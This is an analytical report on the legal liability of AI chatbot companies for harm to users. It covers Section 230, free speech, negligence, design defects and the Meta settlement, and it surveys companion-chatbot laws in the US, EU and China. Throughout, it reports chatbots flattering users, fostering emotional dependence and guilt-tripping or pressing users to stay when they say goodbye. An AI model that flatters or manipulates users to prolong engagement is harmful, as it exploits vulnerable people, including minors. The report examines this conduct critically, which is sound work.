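Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's case, but OpenAI listed it among its defences against the Raines. The best argument for applying Section 230 is that a model learns from text other people wrote and responds to what the user types, so it merely rearranges information from others. That argument works fairly well for a chatbot that quotes a web page but badly for a message telling a particular boy that the chatbot understands him, because nobody else wrote that message.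 At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that artificial intelligence that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond picking and choosing among other people's content, and so might not be protected. His remark is not law, and no appeals court is known to have settled the point.

### Why the First Amendment may be a stronger one

The plaintiffs in the social media cases overcame First Amendment defenses by arguing that infinite scroll affects children regardless of what the posts contain. That argument is much harder to make about a chatbot's personality, because flattery, declarations of love and pleas to stay are all speech. If a jury finds a chatbot defective because it flatters users, it is objecting to what the chatbot said, and the company can fix the defect only by changing what the chatbot says.

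Florida's complaint counts ChatGPT's "first-person pronouns, emotive language" as false claims to be human. An order based on that claim could end up regulating which pronouns a chatbot may use. Kuhl compared Instagram's features to the paper in a book of sonnets, but the alleged defect in a chatbot is in the words it produces.

Courts have usually been unwilling to hold publishers liable when someone dies after encountering their work. In the 1980s and 1990s, parents lost suits that blamed suicides on rock music and Dungeons & Dragons. But a chatbot, unlike a song, responds to one person, who may just have said that they want to die. That makes it more like a private conversation, where the law is less settled. In 2014 Minnesota's supreme court held that the state could punish a man for assisting a suicide but not merely for encouraging one. Massachusetts's highest court was stricter in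 2019, when it upheld the conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself.

Those cases had a human speaker, but Conway left open whether anyone is speaking through a chatbot. She drew on an opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the First Amendment might apply differently once a company hands its decisions to an AI system. OpenAI could argue that the replies Adam Raine read are its own expression because it chose the training and the written principles behind them, even though it didn't choose the sentences themselves.

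That argument would weaken a company's Section 230 defense, because the more the company claims the words as its own, the harder it becomes to say that somebody else provided them. In 2024, a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to TikTok, holding that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and therefore fell outside Section 230. A chatbot company can partly avoid this problem by relying on its users' right to read what they like, as Character Technologies did.

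The plaintiffs' safest claims are therefore probably those that don't challenge the chatbot's wording. A court could find a company negligent for failing to check ages, alert a parent or cut off a conversation after repeated warnings of self-harm, without ruling on how the chatbot should talk. Claims about memory fall in between, since a company can turn memory off without rewriting replies, though the replies will change. Claims about flattery are the hardest, and flattery is also the defect most directly connected to what companies reward in training.

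## Which metrics and design choices could show that harm was foreseeable?

For most claims, a plaintiff who overcomes the free speech defence must still prove that a reasonable company would have foreseen the harm.

The jurors in K.G.M.'s case found that Meta knew, or reasonably should have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way (Los Angeles County Superior Court, *Verdict Form — Meta*, 2026). They found the same about YouTube (Los Angeles County Superior Court, *Verdict Form — YouTube*, 2026). The "should have known" standard matters a great deal for chatbots because it covers a company that never checked whether its product was dangerous.

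### What does a company have to foresee?

Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Vasilenko v. Grace Family Church*, a plaintiff claiming negligence must show that the defendant had a duty to take care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. The judge and the jury each consider foreseeability separately.

In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), the California Supreme Court considered foreseeability in general terms when deciding whether a company owed a duty of care. A truck driver for the supermarket chain Ralphs stopped beside a freeway to eat a snack, in an area reserved for emergencies. Another driver veered off the road, hit the truck and died. Ralphs argued that it owed him no duty. The judges asked only whether drivers in general sometimes leave the road and hit parked vehicles, which they do. Whether this trucker should have stopped in this spot was a question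 for the jury, which found the trucker 10% at fault.

In a chatbot case, the judge would decide whether this kind of chatbot can foreseeably cause this kind of harm to users, and the jury would decide whether the company acted reasonably given what it knew. Some states leave even more to the jury, and the Restatement Third of Torts, an influential summary of American law, generally leaves foreseeability out of the judge's decision about duty.

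Internal metrics are mainly evidence of whether a company breached its duty, which is a question for the jury. In August 2026, California's highest court ruled on claims that the drug company Gilead had delayed a safer HIV medicine to protect its profits. Writing for the majority in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Groban (2026) said that a company's internal deliberations don't help decide whether it had a duty, but can help a jury decide whether it breached one. He also said that foreseeability must be judged by the information available at the time, and quoted an earlier court's remark that "with hindsight, everything is foreseeable".

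A company can foresee a risk and take it without being negligent, as sellers of kitchen knives do. Jurors weigh the probability and size of the harm against the cost of preventing it. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. A $1 million precaution that removes a 5% chance of a $40 million loss prevents $2 million of expected harm, so the company should take it.

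The burden of a precaution includes any loss to users, which may be very small for some chatbot precautions. OpenAI tested "safety summaries", part of its work on recognizing risks that become clear only over time, and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. A similar result for a precaution the company had rejected would help a plaintiff argue that users would have lost little if the company had adopted it.

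### Design defects and warnings

A company can lose a design defect claim even if it behaved sensibly. California's rule comes from *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (Tobriner, 1978), in which falling lumber injured a construction worker as he jumped from a loader that had no seat belt or roll bar. Under that rule, a plaintiff can prove a defect by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits.

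Under the second test, jurors consider how grave and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what disadvantages that design would have had for the company and its customers. They may use hindsight. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The way people use the product must be foreseeable, and a chatbot company can hardly claim it didn't expect people to confide in its product.

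The Restatement's rule on product design is narrower. It covers only foreseeable risks that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced, so the plaintiff needs evidence of both the risk and the alternative.

Under the California precedents that Groban reviewed, someone who sues a manufacturer for negligence generally also has to prove that the product was defective. K.G.M. didn't have to, because Judge Kuhl had held that social media platforms were not products. A chatbot company that convinces a court that its chatbot is not a product may avoid strict liability, but plaintiffs who sue it for negligence may then not have to prove a defect.

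A failure-to-warn claim depends most directly on the company's knowledge of the risk. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.*, an electrician claimed that asbestos had damaged his lungs. Panelli (1991) held that manufacturers could defend themselves with evidence that nobody could have known of the risk from the science available when they sold the product. A company therefore has to warn about risks it discovered or could have discovered.

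*What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, predicts that failure-to-warn claims will matter more for AI than they have for social media. It lists emotional dependency among the risks that plaintiffs will say companies should have known about. No jury has yet decided such a claim against a chatbot company.

### Intent and causation

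A company that foresees a few thousand users becoming dependent on its product, regrets this and launches anyway may be negligent without being malicious. The jurors in K.G.M.'s case considered malice, oppression and fraud on a separate form, the *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*. These findings required "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the one for negligence.

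Causation is also a separate question, because a company may know that its product hurts some users and still not have hurt the person who is suing. K.G.M.'s jurors therefore answered the "substantial factor" question separately. They voted 10–2 against the companies, according to ABA Journal, so a plaintiff apparently doesn't need an official diagnosis of addiction to convince most of a jury.

### Which chatbot records would matter?

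In Bloomberg Government's *Digital Addiction Litigation Tests Product-Liability Limits* (2025), Gregg Goldfarb, an injury lawyer, recommends that plaintiffs request internal messages about engagement, "stickiness" and screen metrics. He cites engineers who discussed a 17% rise in session length after a redesign, but doesn't name the company or the case. Even if the figure is right, it shows only that people used the app for longer.

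The table lists the chatbot records most likely to matter, if a company kept them. It describes possible evidence, not findings about any company.

| Record | What it could show | Where it would help a plaintiff | Best innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return-rate target | Teams had a reason to bring people back | Breach, if the company kept the target after learning of harm | People return to useful products |
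| Session length | How much people used the chatbot, and whether the company wanted more | Breach; causation, for one user's own history | Coding and research take hours |
| Weight on thumbs-up ratings in training | How strongly the company rewarded approval | Design defect, since a lower weight is a specific alternative | Users also reward correct answers |
| Sycophancy scores | How often each version endorsed mistaken or harmful beliefs | Breach; knowledge of a risk that called for a warning | Artificial test questions may not predict real conversations |
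| Rates of emotional reliance | Roughly how many users showed signs of dependence | Foreseeability; failure to warn | False alarms, or users who were already isolated |
| Very long or late-night sessions | The company could have spotted a particular person in trouble | Breach, if it did nothing; causation | Night shifts, deadlines and wrong time zones |
| Replies to goodbyes | The chatbot pressed people to stay after they said they were leaving | Design defect; intent, if staff wrote or rewarded the replies | The model imitated fiction, or a user wrote the character |
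| Unprompted messages | The company restarted conversations and chose when | Breach; design defect | Users asked for reminders |
| Estimates of users' age | The company had reason to think a user was a child | Foreseeability of harm to minors; breach | Age estimates are often wrong |

A return-rate target alone is weak evidence that harm was foreseeable, because an accounting software company probably has one too. It is stronger evidence if a company kept the target after learning that what brought users back also made some of them dependent. A lawyer would therefore look for dated records of the target, the warning and the decision that followed.

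OpenAI's public record comes close to this sequence. The warning from its study with MIT came before the reported target of 5% more daily users. In October 2025, the same month as the target, OpenAI published an estimate of how many users showed signs of emotional attachment. But it also announced that it had greatly reduced bad replies to those users, and nobody has shown that it pursued the target by making ChatGPT encourage more attachment. The sequence would justify demanding the documents, but it falls well short of proving negligence.

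A public admission can also change the meaning of an ordinary metric. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations. A chart of session length, until then mostly a business record, now also showed how many people were having such conversations. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, which would help the company argue that it had responded.

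K.G.M.'s jurors had to decide what Meta should have known about danger to minors. A chatbot company that estimates its users' ages will find it harder to say that it didn't know children were using its product, which gives it a reason not to estimate them. But age estimates can also help a company protect children better, and a company that avoids making them can expect lawyers to ask why.

### What OpenAI's estimates show

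OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated how many people showed signs of serious distress or attachment in a given week. The number of people in each row assumes 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
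| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The message figure for suicide also counts signs that are less explicit than those in the user figure. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates might change significantly. To find enough of the rare cases, OpenAI has to tolerate false alarms, much as a test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

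The estimates also don't measure whether ChatGPT made anyone better or worse. This includes the attachment figure, which is the most relevant to engagement because it counts the warning signs OpenAI was looking for, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

The figures on improvement may be more useful to a plaintiff. OpenAI estimated that its update had cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%, compared with the version of GPT-5 it had released on 15 August. On a deliberately difficult test, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50% to 97%. If the company could make these improvements in about ten weeks, a safer chatbot was evidently feasible.

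OpenAI could argue that experts still disagree about what a good reply looks like. Clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. That argument is fair for borderline conversations, but weaker for a reply that nearly all clinicians would reject.

The estimates are of limited use because they show what OpenAI knew in October 2025, and Adam Raine had died that April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company had never examined its users' emotional attachment before its study with MIT, which one of the researchers described as "going into the darkness". Someone who became dependent in 2023 would therefore have to argue that OpenAI should have studied attachment sooner.

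### A hypothetical launch

A hypothetical company has a chatbot with 100 million weekly users. It gives a warmer version to 100,000 of them and keeps another 100,000 on the current version. Seven-day retention is 60% with the current version and 61% with the warmer one. An automated detector finds signs of emotional reliance in 150 users of the current version (0.15%) and 200 users of the warmer one (0.20%).

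Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so the increase is probably real. If everyone responds as the test groups did, a full launch will bring back a million more people and add 50,000 to the number who show signs of reliance. The company launches the warmer version without a warning.

A plaintiff would say that the company could hardly have had better notice, because its own randomized experiment linked the change to more reliance. The company also had a safer alternative: it could have kept the existing version and given up only one percentage point of retention.

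The company would reply that these signs don't prove anyone was injured. Someone who tells a chatbot that it understands them better than their husband may be having a bad week. The detector makes mistakes, and nobody has examined the people it flagged. The launch also brought back 20 extra users for every additional person flagged, and many of those users probably returned because the chatbot helped them.

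Arguing that some users were flagged by mistake could hurt the company's case. Suppose 0.1% of users in each group were flagged by mistake. Then the warmer version doubled the genuine cases, from 0.05% to 0.10% of users. Mistakes help the company only if the warmer version produces more of them, perhaps because people write more affectionately to a warm chatbot. The company could check by having clinicians read the 350 flagged users' conversations, and a jury might wonder why it hadn't.

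The company's point about injuries is much stronger. Suppose each extra returning user is worth $10 a year, so that keeping the old version costs the company $10 million, and each serious injury does $100,000 of harm. Under Hand's formula, the launch is negligent if more than 100 of the 50,000 people, or one in 500, are seriously injured. No published study gives that rate for emotional reliance. The calculation also leaves out milder harm and any benefit to the extra users, which could change the answer in either direction.

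Even if the launch was negligent, an individual plaintiff would have trouble proving that it caused their harm. With the warmer version, 200,000 people show signs of reliance, but 150,000 of them would have shown those signs anyway. If we know nothing else about a user who shows them, the chance that the launch was the cause is 25%. A plaintiff normally has to show that the chance is more than 50%. For this reason, some American courts have asked for evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals.

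Transcripts could improve the plaintiff's odds, for example by showing an ordinary user becoming attached soon after the update. The company's argument about false alarms would also help the plaintiff here, because if the genuine risk had doubled, the chance would rise from 25% to 50%. A state that sued over a misleading promise of safety might not have to identify the injured users.

### Does liability punish companies for studying harm?

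This hypothetical company would have had an easier time in court if it had never counted signs of reliance. A competitor that launched the same chatbot but measured only retention would have no such chart to hand over. If the competitor fares better in court as a result, companies will be discouraged from doing research that could protect users.

California's highest court took this worry seriously in the Gilead case. The patients conceded that Gilead's existing drug was not defective, but alleged that the company had shelved a safer one. The majority feared that liability would make drug companies avoid early studies of alternatives, since a promising result could later be used against them in court. Groban extended the worry to companies in other industries, including carmakers that test new safety technology. The court held that Gilead had no duty of care to these patients when it decided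 whether and when to develop the other drug.

Justice Kelli Evans, the only dissenter, replied that Gilead had produced no evidence that companies stop doing useful work where ordinary negligence rules apply. She would have let a jury decide what the company knew and whether its delay was reasonable.

The Gilead ruling would help a chatbot company that set aside a partly tested safer model much more than it would help the company in the hypothetical launch. Gilead's evidence came from a two-week trial in which 20 people took the new drug. Finishing the work would have cost an estimated $100 million, and federal regulators could still have refused approval. In the hypothetical launch, the company tested its change on 100,000 people and could have kept the old version, losing only the added retention. The ruling also didn't change ordinary claims over defective designs and missing warnings.

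One reply to the objection is that a company can't avoid liability just by failing to investigate. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that manufacturers must test their products and keep up with scientific research. Panelli also asked what a manufacturer could have known, but he was discussing publicly available science, and the best evidence about chatbot dependence is often in private logs. Still, outside researchers have now published enough on emotional reliance that a large chatbot company would struggle to explain why it had never checked its own users for it.

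Jurors could also draw an inference from what a company chose not to measure. A two-person start-up may not know how many of its users are dependent. But if a company tracks return visits by the hour and has never asked whether any users are trying to cut down, a jury could reasonably count that choice against it. Courts often let jurors assume that records a company destroyed would have hurt its case, but it is much less settled whether jurors may assume the same about a study the company never ran.

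These replies reduce the advantage of ignorance without removing it. A damning chart persuades jurors more than the lack of one, and malice is very hard to prove without internal records. But research can also help a defendant. If the hypothetical company had seen the rise in reliance and withdrawn the warmer version, the same chart would be excellent evidence that it took care.

The law could also protect some research directly. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, partly to avoid discouraging companies from making one. This rule could limit how plaintiffs use OpenAI's October update. A 2005 federal law protects hospitals differently, by keeping certain safety reports out of most lawsuits while leaving patients' ordinary medical records available.

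A similar law for chatbots could protect researchers' analysis while leaving conversation logs and launch decisions available to plaintiffs. But companies would be tempted to label embarrassing memos as safety research, and a broad law might have kept Meta's Project Mercury slides from becoming public. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by protecting only research that a company publishes or gives to an independent body within a fixed time.

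## What do settlements and laws now require?

Settlements, court orders and statutes set requirements for companies in advance, whereas a jury judges a company's choices after somebody has been hurt. These requirements may limit how long people can use a product, mandate a warning, or restrict a feature such as autoplay. Much more rarely, they restrict what the company tries to maximize.

The difference matters because a company can obey a rule about features and still pursue the same target by other means. If a state bans autoplay, a team whose bonus depends on time spent will look for other ways to increase time spent.

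### What Meta agreed to

Judge Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment between Meta and the states on 26 August 2026, the day the parties filed it, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The judgment was already in force in September, when some news reports still described the deal as awaiting approval. Meta has six months to make the product changes, which apply to users aged 13 to 17.

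The main change is a default limit for teenagers of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook combined. Meta must also block teenagers from both apps between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction, and neither applies to direct messages. Teenagers will get a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when their total for the day reaches 60 and 90 minutes, according to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) calls the time limit a "hard cap", although a parent can remove it.

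Two hours is also well above Instagram's internal figure for 2026, an average of 46 minutes a day per user. That average includes adults and leaves out Facebook, but it suggests that the limit will mostly affect heavy users. Meta could get a teenager who now spends 40 minutes a day to spend twice as long and still be well within the limit.

The judgment's injunctive terms, which govern Meta's conduct, do not limit its internal engagement targets. Meta could therefore keep the 46-minute goal and still comply fully.

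Several of the feature changes should still reduce use. Meta must stop most notifications to teenagers from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours. In a presentation from May 2020, Meta's staff drew an arrow from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and another to "Less Time Spent". Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers by default and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

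The changes to the feed are weaker. Teenagers will be able to turn off autoplay and choose a feed that isn't personalized, and parents can require either setting, but infinite scroll stays. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, called the optional feed "a major missed opportunity" because few people change their settings (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). Meta's own records on optional protections support that point. She also doubts that a chronological feed is the right alternative, because users tend to dislike it. She would have let users choose the topics and people that a recommendation system draws on.

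An independent auditor, agreed on by Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices, will check whether Meta complies. The auditor can inspect raw data, internal documents and communications, and Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). No outsider is known to have comparable access to a chatbot company. But the auditor's job is to evaluate the agreed changes, so an ambitious target for how much time teenagers spend on Meta's platforms would probably not count as a breach. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, says the states apparently also have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, researchers and parents are unlikely to see the data.

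### The payments that depend on rivals

Meta's total of about $18 billion includes a separate settlement with Texas, which ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture* puts at more than $1 billion. Meta has committed to pay about $12.7 billion of this over ten years. It will pay the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and each pays a matching amount. Half of that $5.3 billion depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. Bansal and Hendrix report that the settlement also names Snap among the competitors whose conduct matters.

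If both rivals paid, the states would collect about $16 billion more, including Meta's share, so Meta has given them a strong financial reason to pursue its competitors. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) also describes tighter restrictions on Meta if other platforms agree to similar terms, with a daily limit of one hour and a night block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

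The arrangement fits Meta's argument that teenagers restricted on one app switch to another, in which case only an industry-wide rule would give them a break. It also benefits Meta commercially, because a rival with no time limit could otherwise take its users. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) suggests that Google and TikTok may pay to avoid being sued. Calvert calls the deal "a 10-year experiment" because Meta's obligations expire after 10 years and its rivals may never join.

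### Did the states get enough?

James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said the deal proved that "the prospect of paying real money works". Mick Tobin of the advocacy group Young People's Alliance welcomed the quieter notifications, hidden likes and optional feed as protections young people had demanded for years.

Katharina Kopp, deputy director of the advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, made the criticism most relevant to engagement. In *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), she argues that Meta sells young people's attention to advertisers and that the settlement leaves this business unchanged. She calculates that $1.7 billion a year is about ten days of Meta's profit.

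Kopp is mostly right, but a time limit affects the business a little, because Meta can't sell ads for minutes that teenagers don't spend on its platforms. Under the judgment, Meta still has an incentive to fill the permitted two hours. It could also try to earn more from each minute, for example by showing more ads.

Meetali Jain, whose organization Tech Justice Law is suing OpenAI, thinks the settlement relies too much on parents. It does give them a lot of power, since they can remove the time limit and the night block. Default settings tend to stay in place, but a 15-year-old who wants more time on Instagram can keep asking a parent to change them.

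Other critics worry about privacy. Within a year, Meta must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a required level of accuracy. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Jackson that this will force Meta to collect more data about all its users. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) also calls for more action on the company's data practices. Kopp objects that Meta will build the systems that identify children, although it has a commercial interest in the results.

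The settlement does very little about chatbots. Its rules can extend to new Meta platforms, but not to products whose primary function is AI or chatbots, so a Meta companion app could launch without the two-hour limit. By its own terms, the judgment also doesn't set a standard of care elsewhere, so a family suing OpenAI can't use it to define what every careful company must do.

By early 2027, a default time limit for teenagers should be running on two of the world's largest apps, which may still help such a family show that a safer design was feasible. American evidence rules generally prevent lawyers from using a settlement to prove fault, but anyone will be able to see how the product works.

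### What a judge was willing to order

New Mexico did not join the deal. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino that the deal did not go as far as what his state had already won (*Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, 2026). The deal can be compared with Judge Biedscheid's order of 6 August.

| | Settlement with the states | New Mexico order |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two hours a day by default; a parent can lift it | 90 hours a month, with no exception for parents to grant |
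| Night | Apps blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. by default | No block on the apps |
| Notifications | Mostly off at night and in school hours | Mostly off at night and in school hours |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | Hidden unless a parent agrees |
| Infinite scroll | No change | No change |
| Autoplay | Teenagers can turn it off | No change |
| Recommendations | Optional non-personalized feed | No change |
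| Oversight | Independent auditor | Meta's own reports to the court, twice a year |
| Chatbots | New AI products excluded | No romantic or sexual interactions with minors |
| Duration | Ten years for most terms | Five years |

Torrez is right about chatbots and about who can lift the time limit. But 90 hours a month averages three hours a day, and a teenager could use ten of those hours on a single Saturday. The settlement is clearly stronger on night use, which was a known problem. Meta's staff reported in August 2022 that 7.4% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week were on it at hours that probably displaced sleep, according to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

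Biedscheid agreed with the state that infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations help make it very hard for teenagers to stop using the apps, but he declined to restrict these features. He thought it would be unfair to restrict Meta alone when its competitors use the same features, and that the limits might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. He considered notifications and like counts much less connected to content.

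He was blunter about the state's requests concerning the recommendation algorithm, which he called "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". Granting them, he wrote, would be like "putting the factory in receivership in order to abate its pollution". He also refused to appoint a child safety monitor, because the state had not explained what standards the monitor would apply.

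Regulating an engagement objective by ordering a company to stop designing for compulsive use is hard to enforce, because nobody can tell exactly when the company has obeyed. An order that forbids bonuses based on teenagers' time spent would be much easier to check, since the company either pays them or doesn't. Biedscheid's order includes no such ban.

The settlement also avoided a legal obstacle to age checks. Biedscheid concluded that federal children's privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to collect children's data, even to identify users under 13. He adopted Meta's own proposals, which he called "far from ideal or sufficient". The settling states could do more because, ComplexDiscovery reports, they agreed to waive certain privacy claims over the data Meta needs to detect young children.

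Biedscheid dealt with chatbots in three paragraphs. He noted that Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers evade its safety tools, yet claimed to be surprised that they misused its chatbots. He wrote that such misuse was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". He ordered Meta to prevent minors in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults from using them to simulate such interactions with a minor.

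That passage does not discuss free speech, although the order restricts what a chatbot may say much more directly than a ban on infinite scroll would restrict anyone's posts. The limits on sexual speech to minors are probably easy to defend. The word "romantic" is broader, and Meta will have to decide whether it covers a chatbot that tells a lonely 16-year-old it missed him.

### What companion chatbot laws require

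On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). Several legislatures had already acted.

| Law | Main requirements | Who enforces it | How a breach could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | A protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts; regular notices that the companion isn't human | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Complaints and investigations |
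| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | A similar protocol; reminders for minors to take a break; limits on sexual content for minors | Injured users, who can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Users' own transcripts; annual reports from July 2027 |
| Washington's HB 2225, passed in 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar notices and protocols; a ban on "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors | The attorney general and injured users, under the consumer protection law | Transcripts and outside tests |

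California and New York mainly require warnings. In California, a chatbot company must remind users it knows to be minors, "at least every three hours" of continuing interaction, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. New York requires companies to remind users of all ages at the same interval that they are talking to a machine, but not to suggest a break. A girl who talks to a companion for 20 minutes at a time, twelve times a day, spends four hours with it and may never trigger the reminder.

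The three-hour figure also looks high compared with the few minutes a day that participants averaged in the MIT and OpenAI trial. Ordinary companion users may spend far longer than those participants, but most people who become attached to a chatbot probably do so in sessions much shorter than three hours.

New York's law defines a companion partly by two practices that keep people talking. The product remembers earlier conversations to "facilitate ongoing engagement", and it asks unprompted questions about the user's emotions. The law doesn't restrict either practice, but it requires products that meet the definition to have a suicide protocol and a notice.

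California's definition covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A general assistant with memory could plausibly fall within it, even if its developer never markets it as a friend. The law exempts some products, such as customer service bots.

From July 2027, companies covered by the California law must report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year, and describe their protocols for suicidal users. They don't have to report how long people use the chatbot or how many show signs of dependence. OpenAI has published an estimate of emotional attachment among its users, so a company can produce such a figure.

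Washington goes further for minors by restricting how chatbots behave. It forbids techniques such as excessive praise meant to build attachment or prolong use, and feigned loneliness or guilt when a user tries to leave. The law may not cover the tactic that kept people longest in the experiments on goodbyes, which was to hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. Such a hint doesn't simulate distress, so a company could argue that the law permits it. Oregon passed a similar law on companion chatbots in 2026.

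One advantage of Washington's approach is that outsiders can test it. An investigator can open an account as a teenager, say goodbye 200 times and count the replies that guilt-trip the user for leaving, much as researchers have done with six companion apps. The investigator doesn't need to know why the chatbot produces those replies.

### Rules that come closer to the objective

Before passing SB 243, California legislators removed a broader provision that would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates" or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. Read literally, the provision might have covered an AI tutor that encouraged a student to practise every day.

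A separate bill, AB 1064, would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably optimize engagement at the expense of specified safeguards. It also covered chatbots that put validating a child's beliefs ahead of facts or safety. The bill had a much better target, because it let a company seek more use until doing so conflicted with protecting the child. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it might in effect be a total ban on minors using such products.

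The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has asked companies about engagement optimization but has not regulated it. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they run companion chatbots, including how they "monetize user engagement" and test for harm to children. The answers could contain the kind of records that made the social media cases revealing. But the FTC issued the orders under its power to study industries, which carries no penalty for what a study finds, and no report was publicly known as of early December 2026.

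European regulators have come closest to treating engagement metrics as warnings that a company must act on. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the act with its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. The Commission accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it.

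TikTok rejected the findings, and no final decision is known. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has said that TikTok may have to change its basic design, such as by disabling infinite scroll over time and adding effective breaks. This approach still regulates features, but it starts from the company's duty to examine its own data and respond. A company that never checked for compulsive use would breach that duty, so it would gain less from ignorance than it can under American negligence law.

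The EU's AI Act applies directly to chatbots. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age. National authorities enforce both bans, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

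The manipulation ban covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. A company therefore couldn't avoid it just by showing that it never meant its chatbot to mislead anyone, which matters if a model learned to flatter by accident. The ban also requires significant harm, which would be harder to prove. The month-long trials of chatbots found little or no average effect on mental health, so a regulator would probably need a case about identifiable people, such as a user whom the chatbot persuaded not to see a doctor. The ban would be difficult to apply to ordinary flattery that keeps people coming back every day.

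### China's rules on emotional interaction

China has the most specific national rules for companion chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with four other departments, and they took effect on 15 July 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). They cover services that imitate a human personality and provide "sustained emotional interaction".

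The word "sustained" affects which chatbots the rules cover. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the definition in the December 2025 draft might cover only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final wording is narrower, but a general assistant with a warm manner and a memory could still be hard to classify.

China's rules require companies to take measures against addiction and give extra protection to minors and elderly users. Companies must also assess a service's safety and report to the provincial authorities before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). American authorities, by contrast, would usually learn of a problem from a complaint, a lawsuit or a journalist. The Chinese system depends on how honestly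 companies assess themselves and how closely officials read the results.

China's draft rules included a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use and required emotional companions to let users leave easily, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The draft also told companies not to make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a design goal. This directly restricts the objective, but the restriction is narrow because hardly any company writes down dependence as a goal. The documents in the social media cases mostly contain goals for minutes of use and daily users, which a company can pursue while hoping that nobody becomes dependent.

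China can also restrict what a chatbot says without facing the constitutional lawsuits an American state would expect, so its rules show what a regulator can write more than what California could enforce.

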